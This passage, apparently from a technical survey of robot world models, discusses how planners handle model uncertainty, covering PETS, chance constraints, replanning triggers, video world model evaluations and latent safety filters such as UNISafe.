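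The locomotion scores are better evidence for long rollouts than for the Bayesian principle. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, so that it could not learn from its history as the bandit policy did, the average locomotion score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. They suggest that a single observation may often be enough to identify the right model in these tasks. In the mazes, removing memory lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

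The choice between worst-case and average-case reasoning depends largely on how much the agent could lose by testing the uncertain option. For the warehouse robot, the dry route returns 70 and the icy shortcut returns 87 if the wheels grip. Suppose a skid would jam the robot for the rest of the task and bring the return down to about −100. A worst-case robot takes the dry route. A Bayesian robot that has to commit in advance takes the shortcut only if it puts the chance of grip above 91%, because below that the shortcut's average return is less than 70. In most cases the two robots would behave identically.

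Now suppose the robot can put one wheel on the ice and back away, which takes two steps. With this test, the Bayesian robot gets 85 if the ice grips and 68 if it doesn't, so testing is worthwhile if the chance of grip is above 12%. The worst-case robot never tests, because 68 is less than the 70 it gets without testing. Average-case reasoning does better when the agent can easily test its guesses while it acts and the data don't already contain a good way of doing the task. If the first mistake can't be undone, or the recorded behaviour leaves little to discover, worst-case reasoning does better. Ni and colleagues suggest adding a penalty back where safety is critical.

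The Bayesian robot also needs its probabilities to be roughly right. In NEUBAY, the chance of grip is the share of the 100 networks that predict it, and on ice that share depends on how networks trained on dry floor extrapolate. If 95 of them predict the same grip on ice as on dry floor, the robot drives straight across. A worst-case robot would stay off the ice if even one network predicted a skid.

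## How should an agent that replans as it acts use its uncertainty?

A robot that puts one wheel on ice and backs away is changing its plan after seeing what happened. An agent using model predictive control can do this at every step, because it executes only the first action of each plan before it observes the result and plans again.

Suppose the warehouse robot's predictions drift by a centimetre per step and its plans cover 25 steps. The last imagined position is off by 25 centimetres, but the robot executes only the first action, then replans from the position it observes. The accumulated error doesn't carry over into the next plan, so a model that is too inaccurate to simulate a whole task may still be accurate enough to choose each action.

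A new observation doesn't correct the model's predictions about places further ahead. If the robot is eight steps from the ice, it will make eight accurate observations on dry floor, and every new plan will contain the same false prediction about grip. The robot gets no contrary evidence until it skids, and even then it knows its true position but its model still predicts that the wheels will grip. If the robot needs two metres to stop, it has to treat its prediction about the crossing as uncertain at least two metres before the ice. Its uncertainty therefore has to affect which plan it chooses, as well as when it replans.

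### PETS: many imagined outcomes for each plan

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a planner that carries uncertainty through the whole rollout. They called it PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It uses a probabilistic ensemble of five networks. At every real step, the agent does the following:

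1. Sample a batch of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. For each candidate, make 20 copies of the current state, known as particles, and assign each particle to one of the networks.
3. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from its network's prediction, and repeat to the end of the plan.
4. Add up the predicted rewards along each particle's path and average the 20 totals.
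5. Shift the sampling distribution towards the candidates with the highest averages, and repeat from step 1 for several rounds.
6. Execute the first action of the best sequence, record the result and start again.

For $P$ particles and a plan of $T$ steps, the score of a candidate is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} r(s^p_\tau, a_\tau)$$

A particle can switch networks at random after every step or keep the same one for the whole plan. Keeping the same one lets the agent separate noise, which spreads out the particles that share a network, from lack of data, which makes the particles' average differ from one network to another.

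PETS matched the final performance of PPO on all four test tasks within 100 trials. On HalfCheetah it used an eighth of the data that soft actor-critic needed. When Chua and colleagues varied the parts of PETS, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network without a predicted variance did worst. How the planner carried the uncertainty forward made only a small difference, so most of the benefit came from training a better model.

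The particles made the planner less sensitive to the length of its plans. When it predicted only a single path, errors compounded and long plans performed poorly. Particles spread the imagined outcomes out until the distant rewards were much the same for every candidate, so those rewards no longer affected the ranking. Chua and colleagues describe this as effectively ignoring the unpredictable. It effectively shortens the planning horizon, but only if distant outcomes are about equally unpredictable for all candidates. If one route stays on familiar floor and another crosses the ice, the planner still averages the icy route's scattered outcomes, and that average may be higher than the familiar route's.

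Training does not constrain the predicted variances away from the training data, where Chua and colleagues saw them occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity. So they limited each variance to the range that occurred on the training data.

### Averaging forecasts is not caution

Averaging gives some protection against model exploitation, because a small error in one network isn't enough to make a plan look best. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 equally good plans looked 3.24 standard deviations too good. Averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce that to 1.45. Real networks share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

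But an agent that maximises the average is indifferent to risk. Here are the returns that five models forecast for three plans:

| Plan | Forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half a standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 9, 11, 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| B | 20, 18, 2, 16, 4 | 12 | 7.48 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3 |
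| C | 11, 11, 11, 11, 31 | 15 | 8.00 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 11 |

PETS would choose B over A, although two of the five models forecast a return of 4 or less for B. Subtracting half a standard deviation from each mean return favours A instead. The two penalized scores are equal when the weight on the standard deviation is $2/(7.48-0.63)$, or about 0.29, and any larger weight favours A.

The right weight depends on the ensemble. If the spreads were eight times smaller around the same means, roughly the understatement that Singh measured, the choice would not change until the weight reached about 2.3. A weight of 0.5 would then seem cautious but have no effect on the choice.

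Subtracting a full standard deviation can also penalise a plan for an unusually good forecast. Every model forecasts at least as high a return for plan C as for plan A, and four forecast a higher one, but C scores lower than A because its forecast of 31 increases the standard deviation. Averaging only the lowest forecasts avoids this mistake, but the score is noisier because it depends on fewer models.

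Either rule fits easily into PETS. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds a cautious planner on PETS, notes that each particle has its own predicted reward. The planner has to combine these rewards, and taking their mean is only one option.

A planner should penalize both noise and disagreement between networks if the goal is to avoid losses, but only the disagreement if the goal is just to avoid exploiting errors in its model.

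### Limits on risk instead of penalties

A constraint, unlike a penalty, rules out risky plans whatever they promise. A chance constraint requires the state to stay within safe limits with a given probability at each planned step:

$$\Pr(s_t \text{ is safe}) \ge 1-\delta$$

If the prediction follows a normal curve and the limit is a straight boundary at $b$, this becomes a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty:

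$$\mu_t + z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma_t \le b$$

Here $z_{1-\delta}$ is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of $\delta$ beyond the boundary. Suppose the shelving is 40 centimetres from the centre of the aisle, and a plan takes the robot 30 centimetres towards it, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The plan passes at 95%, where the margin is 8.2 centimetres, but fails at 99%, where the margin is 11.6 centimetres.

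This limit applies to each step separately. Over 25 steps with independent errors, a 5% risk at each step gives a 72% risk of at least one collision. To keep the total at 5%, the planner could allow 0.2% per step, which widens the margin to 14.4 centimetres.

The margin can also be much too wide, because the imagined robot follows a fixed list of commands while the real one corrects its course. If each step adds an independent error of one centimetre, the imagined spread after 25 steps is 5 centimetres. The real robot sees its position at every step and might stay within a centimetre or two of its path. A planner that ignores those corrections will reject gaps the robot could easily drive through. Control engineers deal with this by planning a steering rule along with the commands, so the predictions include the corrections.

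Gaussian processes are a common model for this kind of planner, since they produce a variance that rises with distance from the data. For a new input $x$, that variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

The kernel $k$ defines how similar two inputs are, $k_x$ compares $x$ with each recorded input, $K$ compares the recorded inputs with one another, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. An exact calculation requires factoring or inverting a matrix with one row per data point, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as much computation. In tests by Chua and colleagues, a planner with a Gaussian process slightly outperformed PETS on the pole-balancing task but needed too much computation to run on the other three tasks.

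The usual kernels also assume that the dynamics are smooth. Chua and colleagues point out that this suits robots poorly, because motion changes abruptly when a foot or a gripper makes contact. It changes just as abruptly at the edge of the ice. Suppose similarity falls off over about a metre and the robot has a single noiseless record from the last dry spot. Ten centimetres onto the ice, the predicted standard deviation would still be only a tenth of its full value, so a chance constraint based on the model would let the robot drive on. Even where the model is right, the normal curve is usually an approximation after the first step, because nonlinear dynamics distort it.

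A stricter design requires every plan to include a way back to safety. The agent starts with a region it knows to be safe and a backup controller that can keep it there. Before the agent executes an action, its planner must also find a sequence of actions that would return the agent to that region under every model within the error bounds. The agent stores this sequence and follows it if it finds no acceptable plan at the next step.

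The robot would then start braking before the ice, at the last point from which it could certainly stop. Caution about outcomes doesn't have to rule out exploration, though. The robot could put one wheel on the ice to collect data if it could back away even with the worst grip its bounds allow.

These methods work only if someone supplies a safe region and a backup controller, and if the error bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere the plan goes. If the aisle the robot treats as safe froze overnight, the return path leads onto ice. The bounds also tend to widen over a long plan until no return path is safe under every error they allow. Both the bounds and the safe region get harder to compute as the state gains dimensions, so these methods are easiest to justify for systems with few state variables and well-understood physics.

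### Skipping a new plan when the old one still holds

Replanning at every step is expensive. In one comparison on HalfCheetah, Chua and colleagues allowed 2,500 candidates per step. With 20 particles each and 30-step plans, that would come to 1.5 million predictions for every action. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, asked when a PETS agent could keep following its existing plan instead. They tried four tests, which the agent runs after each action:

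| Test | What the agent compares | When it replans |
|---|---|---|
| First step alike (FSA) | the latest prediction error with the errors typical right after replanning | the error is above a chosen percentile |
| Confidence bounds (CB) | the observed state with the range the model predicted | the state is outside the range |
| Future trust (FUT) | the states in the old plan with those predicted for the same actions from the observed state | the two predictions differ too much |
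| BICHO | the same two predictions, but for rewards | the two predictions differ too much |

With models trained in advance, how much replanning the agent could skip depended on the task. On pole balancing, it could replan on only 40% of steps with no visible loss in performance, and BICHO still did well at 9%. On HalfCheetah, performance was unaffected at 80% but dropped sharply below 60%. A fixed schedule that skipped every other replan was already close to the limit for this task.

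Remonda and colleagues also used FUT and BICHO while the model was still learning. On pole balancing, BICHO made 28 plans per episode instead of 200. On an arm-reaching task, BICHO replanned on 48% of steps and FUT on 14%, so neither was better on every task. These results come from three runs per task with the best settings for each method. In the earlier experiment, the reported score was the maximum over ten runs, which could hide occasional failures caused by following a plan for too long.

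BICHO avoids so many replans because it ignores errors that hardly change the predicted reward. If a bump moves the robot three centimetres to the left but the remaining commands still lead to the dock, the robot drives on. The weakness is that the new prediction comes from the same model as the old one. When the wheels first slip, BICHO predicts the rest of the trip from the slipped position but assumes normal grip, so the plan may still look fine. FSA can detect the error directly because it tests past errors, which can reveal that the model is wrong. A test based on future rewards is a good way to judge whether an error matters if the model is right about the remaining steps.

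### Comparing the imagined future with the real one

In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network to make this judgement. They work with world action models, which predict future camera images and the actions that should produce them. These models are slow, so the robot usually executes a fixed number of actions before calling the model again. One adaptive method needs a new call for every check, and each check takes 1.9 seconds in their set-up.

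The FFDC verifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the robot's remaining planned actions will work. If the confidence is below 0.5, the robot discards those actions and plans again. FFDC's inputs are the instruction, the images predicted for the recent past and near future, the planned actions and the real observation. Its attention mechanism links each predicted image only to the images and actions that come before it or line up with it in time. FFDC runs in 0.015 seconds because it stores the model's output and processes only the latest camera observation.

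Wang and colleagues train the verifier on segments labelled good or bad. The good segments come from demonstrations and successful attempts, and the bad ones from failures and from demonstrations they corrupted by swapping actions, reversing the gripper, adding noise to the second half or shrinking the last movements.

They tested FFDC on 50 simulated tasks with randomized conditions and on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the Unitree G1D:

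| Actions before replanning | Simulation: success | Simulation: seconds | Real robot: success | Real robot: seconds | Real robot: planning calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 85.7% | 24.5 | 65.8% | 84.4 | 25.4 |
| Always 64 | 87.4% | 13.7 | 61.7% | 38.8 | 6.4 |
| Up to 64, with FFDC | 88.2% | 16.2 | 75.0% | 41.1 | 6.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that FFDC makes 74% fewer planning calls on the real robot than replanning every 16 actions. Nearly all of that saving comes from using longer plans, since the fixed 64-action version makes even fewer calls. The verifier's contribution is the difference in success rate between the last two rows, which is less than one point in simulation and 13 points on the real robot, where the results of actions are less predictable. The real-robot success rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 5%. If that means 20 attempts per task, the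 gain is 16 more successes in 120 attempts.

The verifier's judgements were useful but far from reliable. Wang and colleagues compared them with the results of matched attempts that always executed 64 actions. Those attempts failed 78% of the time when the verifier would have replanned and 32% of the time when it would have continued. The verifier would therefore have interrupted some plans that succeeded, and interrupting a good plan has drawbacks too. On the five hardest simulated tasks, FFDC succeeded 76.4% of the time and the fixed 64-action version 74.0%. FFDC's success rate fell to 71.6% when the verifier didn't receive the predicted images, and to 72.4% when it didn't receive the real observation. Both rates are below the 74.0% achieved with no verifier, although with 500 attempts per version, differences of two or three points could be chance.

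Replanning may also fail to help even when the agent correctly detects that its plan is failing. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) trained a similar verifier that detected 97% of failures in one test with few false alarms. Letting the robot replan after each alarm reduced failures from 86 to 83 in 4,000 attempts at the LIBERO tasks, a simulated benchmark, and made no difference on a harder variant. They explain that the model had learned from successful demonstrations, so once the robot had gone off course, the new plan was no more trustworthy than the old one.

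The proposed remedy, FAVOR, takes as its target the image that the robot should have matched. A vision-language model compares that image with the current view and writes a short instruction, such as to pick up a bottle that the gripper missed. Failures fell to 76 out of 4,000. On the harder variant, success rose from 72.6% to 73.0%. Returning the robot to states familiar to its model is a sensible aim, but most failures remained even though the verifier had detected nearly all of them.

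### How far ahead the plan should look

Replanning triggers decide how much of a plan to execute. The planner also has to decide how much of its imagined future to count when it scores the plan. Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, keep the rollout length fixed and adjust the balance between imagined rewards and value estimates at every step:

$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\bar V(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

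$\bar V$ is the average of several value functions, and $G_{t+1}$ is the score from the next imagined step onwards. With $\lambda_t = 1$, the planner relies on the longer rollout. With $\lambda_t = 0$, it uses the average value of the next state and ignores the rest. (This $\lambda$ is a blending weight and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in MOPO.)

ELVIS lowers $\lambda_t$ as the following quantity rises:

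$$\text{UCB}(\hat s_t) = \bar V(\hat s_t) + \beta\,\sigma_V(\hat s_t)$$

where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation among the value functions. The planner therefore looks less far ahead when the value functions disagree, but also when they agree that a state is valuable. Du and colleagues intend this as a search rule. Once a rollout reaches a promising or uncertain state, the planner stops relying on deeper imagination, and otherwise it keeps looking.

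ELVIS handles uncertainty oddly, because its planner puts more weight on the average of its value functions when they disagree. Suppose the average value of the next state is 60, the longer rollout gives 40, the reward is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With a weight of $\lambda_t = 0.9$ on the longer rollout, the score is 40.6. If strong disagreement lowers $\lambda_t$ to 0.3, the score rises to 52.5, so the disagreement makes the plan more attractive. STEVE instead gives longer rollouts more weight when its value functions disagree. ELVIS also doesn't measure disagreement between world models, so its gate can't detect a wrong prediction that leads to a state whose value the functions agree on.

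Still, ELVIS came first or second on all 14 simulated control tasks with camera images, against two strong methods, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. Plans of 15 steps did much better than plans of five, and replacing the adaptive $\lambda_t$ with a fixed one lowered the average score considerably. It also helped that ELVIS fits several bell curves to the best action sequences and chooses one. When two routes look equally good, such as left and right around a pillar, a planner that fits only one curve may average them and steer at the pillar.

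Du and colleagues also trained a robot in simulation to spray sand evenly onto a surface, then ran it on real equipment where dust blocked the camera. Over five trials, the surface roughness was 2.2 millimetres with ELVIS, 9.3 with DreamerV3 and 16.3 with TD-MPC2. This is good evidence for ELVIS as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the adaptive weight contributed, because the three methods also differ in memory and planning, and the hardware test didn't include a version of ELVIS without that weight.

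Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, ask whether another imagined step is worth its computing cost. RISE is a planner for self-driving cars that imagines up to four steps, each covering about a second. After every step, one small network estimates how much the driving plan would improve with more imagination, and another decides whether to continue. For training, they score the plan $q_h$ at every depth $h$ and calculate

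$$g_h = \max_{j>h}\big[(q_j - q_h) - c\,(j-h)\big]$$

where $c$ is the cost per step. The right choice is to continue if $g_h$ is positive. Say the plan scores 0.88 now, would score 0.87 after one more step and 0.90 after two, and each step costs 0.005. Two more steps gain 0.02 and cost 0.01, so the planner should continue even though the next step alone would make the plan worse.

In tests on recorded driving scenes, RISE used 2.4 imagined steps on average and scored 90.8 out of 100. Stopping at random scored 89.5, and stopping when successive predictions became similar scored 89.7 while using more steps. Similarity is a poor reason to stop because two predictions can agree when nothing is happening or when both miss the same hazard.

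Lu, Yao and colleagues also grouped the scenes by the imagination depth that gave the best plan. For 1,248 scenes, no imagination was best, and imagining all four steps lowered the average score from 89.9 to 88.4. For 2,180 others, four steps were best and raised the average from 88.5 to 91.1. Some of this pattern would appear by chance because they grouped the scenes by their scores. The comparison with random stopping is better evidence that the useful depth varies between scenes and that a network can partly predict it.

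RISE needs examples of danger to learn when looking ahead matters, but ordinary driving logs contain few accidents. Lu, Yao and colleagues therefore used a video generator to turn recorded scenes into accidents, and people checked the results. Training on these clips improved the network's accuracy at identifying the riskier of two futures from chance level to over 90% of pairs. However, the test clips came from the same generator, so real accidents could be harder to recognise.

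### Fewer steps to imagine

An agent can also plan equally far ahead with fewer predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as changing the unit of planning instead of rolling farther. If each of the warehouse robot's one-step predictions adds a centimetre of error, the total error after 100 steps is a metre. A second model that predicts 25 steps at once needs only four predictions, and if each adds 5 centimetres of error, the total is 20 centimetres. The second model helps only if each of its predictions is off by less than 25 centimetres, which is the error the one-step model accumulates over the same 25 steps.

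*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a planner, called ID-WM. Its high-level model takes the current state and a vector of random noise, and generates a state that the agent could reach within a set number of steps. Different noise vectors produce different states, so the planner searches over them for a chain of subgoals that ends at the goal. A low-level model then works out the actions to reach each subgoal. The agent observes its real state after each of these stretches, which keeps the low-level errors from building up over the whole task.

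The search can still exploit the high-level model. Unusual noise vectors can produce impossible jumps, which Zhou and colleagues compare to wormholes. They add a penalty when any component $z_i$ of the noise exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max(0, |z_i|-\tau)^p\big]$$

This keeps the search among the kinds of noise the model was trained on, but it doesn't check whether a particular jump is possible. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds a check of that sort to ordinary planning by inferring the action from each predicted movement and comparing it with the action the planner proposed. A plan that ends near the goal but gets there through impossible movements should fail this test. A dry-floor model's prediction for the ice would probably pass, because the movement matches the command under dry-floor physics.

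Zhou and colleagues report that ID-WM performed 135% better than planning with a single-level world model on simulated navigation and pushing tasks, with the largest advantage on long tasks in unfamiliar layouts. But the agent works through all the subgoals before it makes a new high-level plan. If a skid leaves the robot facing the wrong way after the first stretch, it replans its movements but still heads for the second subgoal in the old plan, even if a different route is now better.

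## Do these methods work for world models learned from images and video?

Most of the models discussed so far predict a short list of physical quantities, such as the 11 numbers in a Hopper observation. Even a small colour image from a robot's camera, at 64 by 64 pixels, contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them describe details that don't affect what the robot should do, such as the colour of the far wall.

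World models for images usually work on a compressed version of each image. An encoder turns the image into a latent state, typically a few hundred numbers whose meanings are learned in training. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and a decoder can turn latent states back into images. The Dreamer family of agents uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which has two kinds of latent state. The filtered state, or posterior, takes the latest image into account, while the imagined state, or prior, is predicted without it. After its starting point, a rollout contains only imagined states, because there are no images of the future.

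Errors are harder to measure in this setting. The warehouse robot's position error can be measured in centimetres, but a distance of 0.8 between two latent states has no fixed meaning. Separately trained models also use different latent coordinates, so the difference between their predictions is meaningless. The usual solution is to keep one encoder and train several small networks to predict the next state in its coordinates. But if that encoder represents ice as dry floor, every network starts from the same mistake. Comparing pixels isn't much better, because a gripper that has just missed an apple looks almost the same as one that holds it, while a change in lighting affects the whole image.

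### Replaying real actions in video models

Some newer world models generate video directly from a starting image and a list of robot commands. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them by giving each model the first image of a real recording and the commands the robot had executed, then comparing the generated video with the recording. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Recordings of human-controlled robots lasted about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed.

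In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. A planner could exploit this model error, because a careless grasp looks as good as a careful one.

The overall score averages three measures: whether each attempt has the right outcome, whether the arm and objects are in the right places, and whether they look right. A vision-language model judges the outcomes. The scores agreed with human preferences in 88% to 93% of paired comparisons. These are the results out of 100 for the five models tested on the AgiBot G2 robot:

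| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |

GE-Sim 2.0 ranks first on both the short test and the full episodes, but the other four models reverse their order between the two, although three of them were nearly tied at 30 seconds. The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so the later predictions must be worse than those scores suggest. If episodes last two minutes and the score averages evenly over time, Cosmos 3 scored about 17 over the remaining 90 seconds and GE-Sim 2.0 about 60.

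GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for the position of the robot's arms across three camera views over full episodes, but only 60 for outcomes. It could follow the commands closely and still show the wrong effect on the fruit. WorldOracle measures how wrong the videos are but doesn't test whether a model could have signalled its errors.

### What disappears from a latent rollout

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, examined whether an obstacle in the road survives in imagination. They trained an RSSM in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with a probe, a small network that estimates from the latent state whether there is an obstacle. They then applied the same probe to filtered and imagined states from 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without:

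| State | Probe's area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Filtered, with the camera image | 0.85 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| After 5 | 0.77 |
| After 10 | 0.74 |
| After 15 | 0.71 |

Disagreement among five prediction networks was no better than guessing at telling sequences with an obstacle from those without one, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. This test is indirect, because disagreement is supposed to reveal bad predictions, not obstacles. But the predictions could lose an obstacle only in sequences that had one, so a useful warning signal should have been higher in those sequences.

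The study used only one trained model, and its probe was trained only on filtered states. Some of the decline may come from applying the probe to imagined states, which it wasn't trained on. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would lower the score once and then leave it level. But a mismatch that grows with every step would produce the same steady decline. They suggest training a probe on imagined states, which would settle the matter, but they haven't done so.

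The car avoided all nine obstacles when it received their coordinates, but none when it had to rely on the latent state. Kwon and colleagues removed six avoidance mechanisms along with the coordinates, so the fading signal may not be the only cause.

A rollout can also keep track of an object but miss a change in the forces acting on it. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, changed the friction under a simulated two-legged walker and compared its real and imagined motion. Their DreamerV3 model received body measurements instead of images, but its rollouts ran in latent space as usual. For each rollout of $T$ steps, they calculated

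$$\text{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert \hat x_{t+1} - \text{kin}(\hat x_t) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x_t$ contains the height and vertical speed of the walker's body, and $\text{kin}$ predicts the next values by assuming constant speed. Footfalls make real motion differ from this prediction, so the measure should change when the feet start to slip.

As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1 times its normal value, the trained gait collapsed and its reward dropped from about 650 to 200. Over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds, a tenfold drop in friction raised the measure by a factor of about 1.7 in the real physics but had no detectable effect in the model. Two more models with different random seeds gave the same result, as did one trained across the full range of friction.

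That last model is the most informative, since the others were trained without any change in friction, but the difference between its response and the real one was within sampling error. Each rollout also began from only five observations, which covered an eighth of a second and less than one gait cycle, so any model would have had little evidence of friction. The study therefore shows that these rollouts failed to respond to friction, but not that the model was incapable of learning about it.

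Berger and colleagues, who found the drift towards familiar states, also trained a decoder to turn latent states into body positions, which they compared with the true ones. In rollouts that started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew, so a disagreement threshold would not have stopped these rollouts. The imagined rewards were also systematically too high. The researchers suggest this is because the trained policy tends to do well in familiar regions, so a rollout that drifts there also drifts towards high reward. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate.

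### Signals tested against actual errors

An ensemble of full video models is rarely practical, because each one may have billions of parameters. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead trained a video model to estimate its own accuracy. Their method, C³, adds a small network that estimates a confidence $\hat q$ for each small part of the generated latent video, which is the probability that the part is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

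One version trains with the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$, where $\hat q$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 if the part is within $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If 80% of parts that look alike are accurate, the average penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, where it is 0.16. At a confidence of 1, it is 0.20.

Mei and colleagues compared these confidences with actual errors on held-out recordings of a real robot arm. They report that the estimates were well calibrated and that confidence was lower where the error was larger. C³ also detected unfamiliar conditions in tests on a physical arm. Because it learns from the model's actual errors, it can in principle catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble would share, if the mistake occurs in the training data. The warehouse robot's dry-floor data would not have taught C³ to assign low confidence to the icy crossing. The survey *Robotic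 Video World Models* (2026) states that such methods guarantee calibration only within the training distribution.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs that need no extra training. Their model has 350 million parameters and generates each frame by gradually refining random noise. They calculated three signals:

- **Round-trip residual:** decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the state has changed.
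- **Flow instability:** measure how much the model's guess at the finished frame moves during the later refinement steps.
- **Seed variance:** generate the next state several times from different noise and measure the spread.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal rose with the rollout's actual error. This is direct, large-scale evidence that the signals detect errors, but the sequences came from the 200 tasks in the training data.

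The same study describes a failure that happens before the first imagined step. When a maze has an unfamiliar layout, the encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The warehouse robot's encoder could likewise turn the icy corner into dry floor. The rollout would then look normal, and the round-trip residual might be low because dry floor is easy to encode. Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated where data were scarce, and they used the signals to decide what to record next. The model adapted to environments outside its training data with as few as 50 new real trajectories.

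### Two remedies with better task scores

In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) build uncertainty into pretraining. They start from large collections of video without recorded actions, where there is often no single correct prediction. A robot filmed at a junction may turn either way, and the number of possible futures grows with time. A model trained to predict only one has to ignore this uncertainty or blur the alternatives together.

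Wan and colleagues' method, HAUWM, trains a probabilistic ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An additional loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. The pretrained model then learns to use actions when it is fine-tuned on a control task. They report that HAUWM significantly outperformed earlier methods on MetaWorld, RoboDesk and the DeepMind Control Suite, three sets of simulated robot tasks.

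These task scores don't establish that the variance matches the error. Variance that grows with the prediction horizon is more sensible than constant variance, but a simple count of steps also grows with the horizon. Suppose the model predicts a spread of 5 centimetres after 25 steps on both dry floor and ice. If the real errors are 5 centimetres on dry floor and 80 on ice, the predicted uncertainty grows correctly with time but is useless for choosing a route. Much of the uncertainty in action-free video also comes from not knowing what the robot will do, rather than from not knowing how the floor behaves.

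Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, filter the rollouts of DreamerV3. They train five small networks to predict the encoded version of the next image and use the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty $u_t$. For each imagined step $t$, they keep a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this uncertainty over many rollouts. A state is risky if

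$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

and the agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky. In a 15-step rollout, four risky states are enough and three are not. Each depth has its own threshold because disagreement normally rises along a rollout. A version that used one threshold for every depth did worse.

The rule allows rollouts to enter unfamiliar states briefly. Liu and colleagues want this because they also reward the policy for visiting states where the networks disagree, so that the agent can then go there and collect data. But a rollout in which the robot crosses the ice in three steps and returns to dry floor could also pass the filter. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe would also make bad rollouts more likely to pass, because disagreement falls back to normal after the first few steps.

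On a CARLA highway, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was 25% higher, roughly in line with the extra distance. The average score rose from 457 to 608 on six image-based control tasks that Liu and colleagues chose because DreamerV3 did poorly on them. Filtering alone improved on DreamerV3 in CARLA, so the gain there didn't come entirely from exploration. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the discarded rollouts with real outcomes, so the filter may have helped by removing wrong predictions or by changing the mixture of training data.

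### Safety filters that treat the unknown as dangerous

A safety filter leaves the robot's usual policy in place and overrides it only when an action looks dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe on a latent world model. It starts with a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which a network learns from labelled examples. The margin is positive in safe states and negative in failures. From it, the agent learns a safety value in imagination:

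$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

Without discounting, $V$ is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it did everything possible to stay safe. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each real action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If $V$ at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

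A model that has never encountered a certain failure can make it look harmless. In one of their examples, an imagined car enters an unfamiliar danger zone and simply reappears somewhere safe. UNISafe therefore counts high uncertainty as a failure in itself:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

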